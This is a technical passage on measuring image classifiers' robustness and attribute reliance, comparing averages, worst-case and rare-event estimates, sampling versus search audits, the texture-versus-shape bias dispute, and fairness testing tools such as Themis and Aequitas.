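One measure between the average and the worst case is $(\mathbb{E}[\ell^q])^{1/q}$, where $\ell \ge 0$ is the loss on a randomly drawn edit. At $q = 1$ this is the mean loss, and as $q$ grows it approaches the maximum. Suppose 99% of edits give a loss of 1 and the remaining 1% give a loss of 10. The measure is then 1.09 at $q = 1$, 1.41 at $q = 2$ and 6.31 at $q = 10$.

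Random draws estimate the mean well but often underestimate the measure at large $q$, because most of its value then comes from a few rare edits. In this example, 50 draws have a 60% chance of missing all of those edits, in which case the estimate is 1 for every $q$.

The researchers instead use path sampling, which starts with ordinary random edits and gradually favours those with higher losses. At step $i$, it draws an edit with probability proportional to its usual probability times $\ell^{t_i}$, while $t_i$ rises evenly from 0 to $q$. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses along the way:

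$$\hat{Z} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\ell(e_i(x))\right)^{1/m}$$

One test combined horizontal flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, rescaling by up to 10% and crops of up to four pixels. The table shows the estimated loss on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Highest loss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.444 | 2.450 | 4.636 | 4.889 | 5.625 |
| Trained on random edits | 0.186 | 0.879 | 1.615 | 1.711 | 2.021 |

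Simple random sampling gave only 3.865 for the ordinary network at $q = 1{,}000$. But the comparison is uneven because path sampling took 20 steps for every value it kept and so ran the classifier far more often.

The measure can also show where the ranking of two networks reverses. Under small pixel changes, an ordinary network had a lower mean loss than one trained against changes found by search (0.453 against 0.733). At $q = 10$ the ordinary network's loss was higher (0.841 against 0.734), and under an attack it was much higher (18.142 against 1.411). Robey and colleagues object that $q$ is hard to choose because its value does not clearly correspond to a level of robustness. This is a disadvantage in an audit report, where a reader can easily understand "all but 1% of edits" but not "$q = 10$".

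### The same five pictures under each measure

Suppose a classifier labels five pictures correctly before editing, and no edit changes a true label. The second column gives the probability that a random edit flips the classifier's label for each picture, which is one minus Han and colleagues' share. The other columns give the remaining measures, using a loss of 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise.

| Picture | Flip probability | Passes at ρ = 5% | Mean of worst 5% of edits | q = 10 | Some edit flips it |
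|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | Yes | 0% | 0% | No |
| B | 0.1% | Yes | 2% | 50% | Yes |
| C | 2% | Yes | 40% | 68% | Yes |
| D | 8% | No | 100% | 78% | Yes |
| E | 90% | No | 100% | 99% | Yes |
| All five | 20% | 60% pass | 48% | 59% | 80% |

Picture E accounts for almost all of the average flip rate. If a developer fixed only E, the average would fall from 20% to 2%, and the worst-case flip rate would fall from 80% to 60%. Fixing only B would also lower the worst-case rate to 60% but leave the average at 20%.

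The 5% tolerance separates C from D, but D would fail just the same if its flip probability were 80%. The mean of the worst 5% also distinguishes B from C, which both pass the 5% tolerance. The measure with $q = 10$ needs no cut-off, but it gives B a value of 50% although only one edit in a thousand flips it. An auditor who can estimate the individual flip probabilities should publish their distribution, since every other column can be calculated from the second.

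### Why rare failures need many samples

Estimating those probabilities is the hard part. If a share $p$ of edits causes failures, the probability that $n$ random edits include none of them is $(1-p)^n$. For picture B, 100 random edits would include no flips about 90% of the time, and about 3,000 are needed for a 95% chance of at least one.

Measuring the probability accurately takes many more edits. For small $p$, the standard error after $n$ edits is about $1/\sqrt{np}$ as a fraction of $p$, so an error of 10% requires $n = 100/p$, or 100,000 edits for picture B. A failure probability of one in 100,000 requires ten million edits, a figure that *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also gives. At one second per edit, that would take almost four months for a single picture.

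Rare-event methods reduce this number by splitting one small probability into several larger ones. If $F_1$ is the set of edits that come somewhat close to a failure, $F_2$ the subset that come closer, and $F_m$ the failures themselves, then

$$\mathbb{P}(F_m) = \mathbb{P}(F_1)\prod_{i=2}^{m}\mathbb{P}(F_i \mid F_{i-1})$$

The tester draws random edits, ranks them by the classifier's margin and keeps the tenth that are closest to causing a failure. The tester then makes small random changes to these edits to produce a new full set, in which every edit is at least as close to a failure as the previous cut-off. This process repeats until the edits cause failures. If it takes five stages, each with a probability of 0.1, the estimated probability of failure is 0.00001. Wang and colleagues estimate that this method takes about 100,000 samples instead of ten million.

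This method uses the classifier's output to move towards failures, as an attack does. But its formula corrects for the selection at each stage, so the result, unlike the score from an optimised audit, estimates how often *randomly sampled* edits fail.

Webb and colleagues tested such a method on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. They had 500 safety conditions, and exact methods had already shown that the network could violate 172 of them. Random sampling with ten billion inputs found no violations for eight of the 172, while the rare-event method found violations for all of them. The rare-event method typically took about three seconds per condition, compared with three minutes for random sampling. However, it made up to 1,000 small changes to each of 10,000 samples at every stage, which would be far too many for a slow image editor.

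The method also depends on a ranking that guides it towards failures. On handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues replaced the usual ranking with one learned from examples of failures, and the average error fell by a factor of 400 to 500. Any such method may miss an isolated failure if nearby edits give no sign of it. An estimate of zero therefore means only that the method found nothing above its smallest detectable probability, so the estimate can't replace a certificate.

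Rare-event estimation can complement a worst-case search. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used both to test whether small pixel changes alter the explanation of a prediction. It used the search to find how bad the change could be, and rare-event estimation to find how common such changes were.

### How much of this covers attribute edits?

Very little published work from 2025 or 2026 applies these measures to edits of named attributes. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists 15 papers on estimating failure probabilities. Twelve use pixel noise, one changes characters in written prompts, and two use semantic changes such as rotation and translation. *PRBench* and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) also define their edits as small pixel changes.

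The nearest recent work, *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts attributes and then uses them to choose a label. The study used image generators with a layer of named attributes, 15 for birds and 18 for a collection of everyday objects and animals, and reversed a random selection of attributes in each picture. On birds, the bottleneck model's labels flipped more often than the ResNet-50's at every number of changed attributes, but only the difference at five attributes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On the other collection, almost no labels flipped for either model.

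Some of the flips on birds may be correct, because changing five attributes of a bird can turn it into a different species. The reference label is the one both models originally agreed on, so the flip rate measures how often predictions change rather than how often they are wrong.

They also calculated certificates for a modified classifier that reverses each attribute with a small probability, repeats this many times and returns the most common label. Each certificate gives a number of attribute changes that, with a stated level of confidence, can't alter this label. To calculate it, they had to estimate how often random attribute changes produce each label for a given picture. This estimate is almost the same as Han and colleagues' share, but for attribute changes instead of pixel noise.

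The same samples could therefore provide the intermediate measures for attribute edits with little extra work. With 15 yes-or-no attributes, one to five of them can be changed in only 4,943 ways. A tester could try every combination on each picture in a sample and calculate the average, the intermediate measures and the worst case exactly for that generator.

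## Which claims about reliance and vulnerability does each kind of evidence support?

People usually summarise a classifier's test results in short claims, such as "it relies on hair colour" or "it is robust to new backgrounds". These claims need different evidence, and a test that settles one may provide little evidence about another. The table covers five common claims.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
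|---|---|---|
| The model relies on this attribute | An average effect over sampled edits and a stated set of pictures, with control edits to rule out leakage | A flip found by a search |
| This attribute matters more than that one | Both average effects on the same pictures, with edit strengths chosen on the same basis | A ranking of scores from searched edits |
| Model A is more biased than model B | The same pictures and sampled edits for both, with the size of each effect | A ratio alone, or edits searched for against only one of the models |
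| An edit to this attribute can fool the model | One permitted edit, sampled or searched for, that produces a wrong label | A change in the average score without a wrong label |
| The model is robust to this attribute | A certificate, or a test of every edit in the family | A small average effect, or a search that found nothing |

### What follows from a flip

A wrong label proves vulnerability on that picture however the tester found the edit, so a sampling audit can prove it as well as an attack can. Assume again that the classifier labels every original correctly and that no edit changes a true label. Let $F_{\text{avg}}$ be the flip rate under sampled edits, $F_{\text{search}}$ the share of pictures that a search manages to flip, and $F_{\text{worst}}$ the share that at least one permitted edit flips. Then

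$$F_{\text{avg}} \le F_{\text{worst}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad F_{\text{search}} \le F_{\text{worst}}$$

An average flip rate of 10% therefore means that at least a tenth of the pictures are vulnerable, apart from sampling error.

The success rate of a search, $F_{\text{search}}$, is not a reliable upper limit on the average, $F_{\text{avg}}$. The search usually flips far more pictures, but Engstrom and colleagues' gradient search on CIFAR-10 did slightly less damage than a single random edit.

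A flip found by a search shows that the classifier's output depends on something in the edit. If control edits rule out leakage, the attribute affects at least one prediction. But the dependence can be tiny on average. If only one in 10,000 equally likely edits flips the prediction for each picture, the average flip rate would be 0.01%, even though an attacker with a good enough search could fool the classifier on every picture.

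Neither a small average nor a failed search proves robustness. But if 3,000 independently drawn pairs of a picture and an edit produce no flips, the tester can make the weaker claim, with 95% confidence, that the flip rate is below 0.1%.

Evidence of robustness can also set an upper bound on reliance. If a certificate covers 97% of the images, the average flip rate can't exceed 3%, however the edits are sampled. The scores may still change substantially without crossing the threshold.

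### Comparing two attributes

To say that one attribute matters more than another, a tester has to decide which changes to compare, such as how many years of age to set against a pair of glasses. One reasonable way is to use how much each attribute varies among the people the classifier will be used on. Suppose that adding or removing glasses changes a smile score by 0.20, and that replacing a person's age with that of someone chosen at random changes it by 0.06 on average. Glasses have the larger effect per edit. But if only 5% of people wear glasses, replacing a person's glasses status with that of someone chosen at random changes the picture in just 9.5% of cases, so the average effect is 0.019. By this measure, age matters about three times as much as glasses.

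Both rankings are correct. The first is useful for finding out what happens to people who wear glasses, but finding out which attribute causes more of the variation in scores requires something closer to the second.

The difference between two attributes also needs its own margin of error. If a share $b$ of the pictures flips only under the first edit and a share $c$ only under the second, the flip rates differ by $b - c$, with standard error

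$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}$$

If $b = 5.5\%$ and $c = 4.5\%$ on 1,000 pictures, the difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −1 to 3, so the tester can't yet say which attribute has the larger effect.

### Three meanings of "relies"

Even a well-measured average supports only one meaning of reliance. People use the word for at least three things:

- **Sensitivity to edits:** the predictions change when a tester changes the attribute.
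- **Use in ordinary predictions:** the attribute helps to produce the classifier's answers on unedited pictures.
- **A learned spurious correlation:** the attribute went together with a label in the training data without being part of what the label means, and the classifier learned to use it.

A smile detector might fail whenever hair turns bright green. This shows sensitivity to green hair, but green hair doesn't affect the detector's ordinary predictions if nobody in its ordinary pictures has it. A bird classifier may use beaks in almost every prediction, but that reliance doesn't make beaks a spurious cue. A correlation in the training data doesn't prove that the classifier learned it. In Goyal and colleagues' test with coloured bars, colour matched the label 90% of the time, yet recolouring a bar had no effect.

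A tester can check whether a classifier ordinarily uses an attribute by weakening that attribute in pictures where it naturally occurs and seeing whether the classifier still answers correctly. Singla and Feizi (2021) did this for 232 ImageNet categories in *Salient ImageNet*. They took the five internal features that contributed most to each category's score in a specially trained network and asked people whether each one belonged to the object. People judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, such as fingers for the category "band aid". They then added noise to the matching regions of the pictures and measured how much the accuracy of several standard networks dropped.

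For the category "drake" (a male duck), adding noise to the region of any spurious feature lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while adding noise to the region of any core feature lowered it by less than 5%. Some of the drop may come from the noise itself, because noisy patches are unusual. That alone would not explain such a large difference unless the spurious regions were also much bigger.

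An earlier method looked for features associated with the network's mistakes. Singla and Feizi point out that this fails when a network classifies every image correctly because of a spurious feature, such as the background. The method then has no mistakes to examine until someone changes that feature.

The third meaning requires evidence about training. The most direct test is to break the correlation in the training data, retrain the network and see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers did this, among other things, in a long-running dispute over texture.

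### Do image classifiers rely on texture?

The dispute concerns convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture. ResNet-50 is one of them. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave such networks pictures with contradictory cues, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these by combining 160 pictures of objects with 48 of textures, from 16 categories. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, the shape bias is

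$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match an image's shape rather than its texture, excluding answers that match neither. It was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and 42.9% for AlexNet, an older network.

The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on a copy of ImageNet in which every picture had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Its shape bias rose to 81%. This is good evidence that the preference for texture came from the training data rather than the network's design. It is less clear whether the correlation between texture and label should be called spurious, since a texture such as fur is a real feature of cats.

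Seven years later, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the texture in the mixed pictures also carried colour and bits of outline, and that it filled the background as well as the object. Participants also had to click on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Their own test weakens one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs, without introducing contradictory cues. To disrupt shape, the researchers cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the squares, using a coarse grid to disrupt the overall outline and a finer one to disrupt the parts. To suppress texture, they smoothed surfaces while keeping edges. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

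| Cue suppressed | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape (3 × 3 shuffle) | 83.2% | 94.3% | 96.5% |
| Local shape (6 × 6 shuffle) | 27.6% | 61.8% | 76.3% |
| Texture (smoothing) | 79.5% | 86.7% | 97.9% |
| Colour (greyscale) | 92.4% | 94.8% | 99.9% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces the dependence.

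The verdicts differ largely because one test measures which cue a network prefers when cues disagree, while the other measures whether the network still classifies correctly when a cue is removed. For example, a network could give each category three points for matching an image's texture and two for matching its shape, then pick the category with the most points. When the cues disagree, it always picks the category that matches the texture, so its shape bias is zero. But if someone removes the texture from an ordinary picture, the right category still has two points and every other category has none, so accuracy doesn't fall.

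Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two cues at once, which helps with this problem. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture, and close to zero with only colour. These results support their view better than the results from suppressing one cue at a time.

The single-cue results also compare edits of unequal strength. In the researchers' measurements, which used nearly the same settings, smoothing left about 52% of the texture signal, while the fine shuffle left only 18% of the shape signal. Some of the gap between 79.5% and 27.6% may therefore reflect smoothing being the weaker edit. The shuffle also creates false edges between the squares. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with great confidence, which probably made the networks look less dependent on every cue than they would on typical pictures.

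So the later study is strong evidence against the claim that these networks need texture to recognise everyday objects, but weaker evidence against the claim that they rely on texture when the two cues disagree. The results also varied with the type of image. ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

### When a ratio makes two models look alike

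The dispute has since moved to how researchers compare models. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right, even though the second recognises each cue ten times as often.

A new set of 6,000 pictures isolates shape or texture as cleanly as possible. It has ten categories that people recognise by shape and ten by texture. The sensitivity score for shape is the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the rank of the correct category among all the network's answers. First place scores 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. The texture score works the same way.

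Texture made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the older, mixed pictures, which suggests that the older pictures exaggerated the preference for texture. The new figure could also change with a different choice of categories, because the researchers chose ones in which each cue would be easy to recognise. Still, people agreed much more about the new textures, scoring 0.80 against 0.29 for the old ones on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

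Separate scores for the two cues can also reverse a comparison between models. On the mixed pictures, networks trained to resist small pixel changes had a much stronger shape bias than an ordinary ResNet-50. On the new pictures, the bias didn't change significantly, and the training hadn't made the networks more sensitive to either cue. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they degraded networks by storing their weights with fewer and fewer bits. The shape bias on the mixed pictures rose while sensitivity to both cues fell. From this ratio alone, a reader might have concluded that the damage had made the networks' vision more like people's.

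None of these tests searched for damaging edits, so they don't show how easily an attacker could fool a network by changing textures.

### Two ways to test software for discrimination

The difference between sampling and searching also arises in testing software that uses tables of personal data instead of images. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presents Themis, a tool that samples random inputs, such as loan applicants, changes a characteristic such as gender, and checks whether the decision flips. It stops when the margin of error is small enough. The result is the causal discrimination score, the share of inputs for which some change to the characteristic flips the decision.

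Themis also calculates a group score, the difference between groups in the share that gets a favourable decision. One program, designed not to discriminate by gender, had a group score of 0.52% and a causal score of 11.27%. Changing the gender flipped more than a tenth of the decisions, but flips in opposite directions almost cancelled out, as they do in a signed average effect.

The causal score is measured on a sample of people, but for each person it takes the worst case over the values of the characteristic. With two recorded genders there is only one other value to try, so the score is an ordinary flip rate. With several characteristics there are more combinations to try, and it becomes a worst-case flip rate. For the same program, the score was 11.2% for gender, 52.5% for gender and race, and 77.2% for gender, race and marital status. Galhotra and colleagues prove that adding a characteristic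 can never lower the score, so the rise from 11.2% to 52.5% doesn't mean that race matters four times as much as gender. By default, Themis draws evenly from all possible inputs, including people who are unlikely to exist. A bank that cares about its own customers can use a realistic set of applicants instead.

*Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) presents Aequitas, a tool that searches for discriminatory inputs. It first draws random inputs until it finds some that the program treats unfairly. It then makes small changes to their non-protected characteristics, such as raising or lowering a value by one, and favours the kinds of change that have already led to more discriminatory inputs. Up to 70% of the inputs it generated were discriminatory.

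That 70% is the share of discriminatory inputs among those the search generated. It could be that high even if only 2% of all inputs were discriminatory, because the tool searches mostly near cases it has already found. To estimate the true share, Udeshi and colleagues use uniform random sampling. They are also careful about interpreting a test that finds nothing. If 1% of inputs are discriminatory, 300 random draws will find at least one about 95% of the time, but they could easily miss a much rarer problem.

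Searching for discriminatory inputs is still useful to developers who need many examples for retraining. Retraining on Aequitas's examples reduced the share of discriminatory inputs by up to 94%. A 2022 survey, also called *Fairness Testing*, explains that most later tools search because random generation often finds few such inputs. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) uses the network's gradients to guide the search.

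### Finding attributes by their average effect

StylEx, described in *Explaining in Style* (2021), chooses image attributes by their average effect on the classifier's scores instead of finding a separate edit for each image. It trains an image generator to rebuild images so that the classifier scores them much as it scores the originals, which pushes the generator to reproduce details that affect those scores. Many of the generator's adjustable numbers, called style coordinates, each control one visible property.

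To explain what would make the classifier answer "young", for example, StylEx starts with faces that it labels "old" and repeats these steps:

1. Move each coordinate up and down on every face and record the change in the score for "young".
2. Average the changes over the faces, and ignore any coordinate that raises the average score in both directions.
3. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
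4. Set aside the faces on which this change had a large effect, and start again with the rest.

Averaging over faces before choosing a coordinate mostly cancels accidental effects on single faces. Everyone in a user study used the word "glasses" to describe the top coordinate for the age classifier.

The fourth step makes the list more varied but changes what the averages mean. Suppose glasses account for 600 of 1,000 faces. If the next attribute changes the score by 0.5 on the remaining 400 and by 0.1 on the 600, StylEx will report an average of 0.5, although the average over all 1,000 is 0.26. Measuring all the attributes again on one common set of faces would make their averages comparable.

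StylEx can also pick the attributes that matter most for a single picture. For one face in the paper, these weren't the attributes with the largest average effects, so an explanation of one decision is a poor guide to what the classifier relies on in general.

Changing up to ten of the top attributes flipped 93.9% of labels for age, but only 25.0% for cats and dogs. With 40 attributes, the rate for cats and dogs rose to 94%, so flip rates depend heavily on how many attributes the test may change. They show that the attributes together are enough to change the label, but not how much each one contributes.

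### From a search to an estimate

A tester can get both discovery and measurement by keeping them on separate pictures:

1. Run a search on one set of pictures and list the attributes that seem to matter.
2. Freeze the edits by writing down each attribute, its direction, the strengths to use and the editor's settings.
3. Apply these edits to fresh pictures without consulting the classifier, along with control edits.
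4. Report the average effects, with wider intervals if there are several attributes.
5. To measure vulnerability, run a new search on the fresh pictures and report its success rate separately.

In the second step, the tester can carry over a rule, such as "add bangs at strengths drawn evenly between 0.2 and 0.8", but not a different edit for each picture, because such edits have no counterpart on new pictures. Searching again on each new picture would give a fair estimate of how often the attack succeeds, but it would not measure the attribute's average effect.

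Suppose a search over 15 attributes finds that editing lipstick flips 45% of a classifier's predicted labels, and the tester keeps lipstick and two other attributes. On 1,000 new faces, the lipstick edit, now held fixed, flips 60 predicted labels, which gives an estimate of 6%. The confidence interval, widened to allow for three attributes, runs from 4.4% to 8.1%. The 45% is still valid evidence of vulnerability if people confirm that the true labels stayed the same.

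Fresh pictures matter even when the search includes its own tests. The language-model agent from Li and colleagues, described earlier, tests and revises its explanation for up to ten rounds. If no explanation passes its check on newly generated pictures, it returns the one that scored best. For example, it found that YOLOv8, a network that locates objects in street scenes, uses crosswalks to detect pedestrians. But the best of ten scores will tend to be too high, for the same reasons as in any optimised audit, so the size of such an effect should be measured on another set of pictures, made after the agent has finished.

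### What a report should disclose

Readers need to know the edit family, the pictures and the search budget to check which claims a test supports. The test report should therefore list the attributes, their ranges and the editor, and say whether attributes can change together and how the tester sampled the edit strengths. It should say where the pictures came from, how the tester selected them and how accurate the classifier was on them before any edit. For the search, it should give the number of steps or queries, restarts and adjustable attributes, the step size, and whether the search had access to gradients. It should also give the share of edits that people rejected because the true label had changed.

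The results of random, worst-of-k and optimised tests belong side by side. Here is how they might look for age edits to 1,000 portraits that a smile detector labels correctly:

| Test | Labels flipped |
|---|---|
| Picture rebuilt without an edit | 0.5% |
| One random edit | 4% |
| Worst of 10 random edits | 17% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 48% |
| Any of the random or searched edits | 51% |

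The 4% flip rate measures reliance under the stated sampling rule, and the 0.5% rate suggests that rebuilding the pictures explains little of it. At least 51% of the portraits are vulnerable. If all the portraits were equally fragile, the worst of ten random edits would flip about 34% of them. The observed figure is 17%, so some portraits are much more fragile than others. If the gradient search had flipped only 10%, the table would have shown that the search was weak, because ten random edits flipped more.
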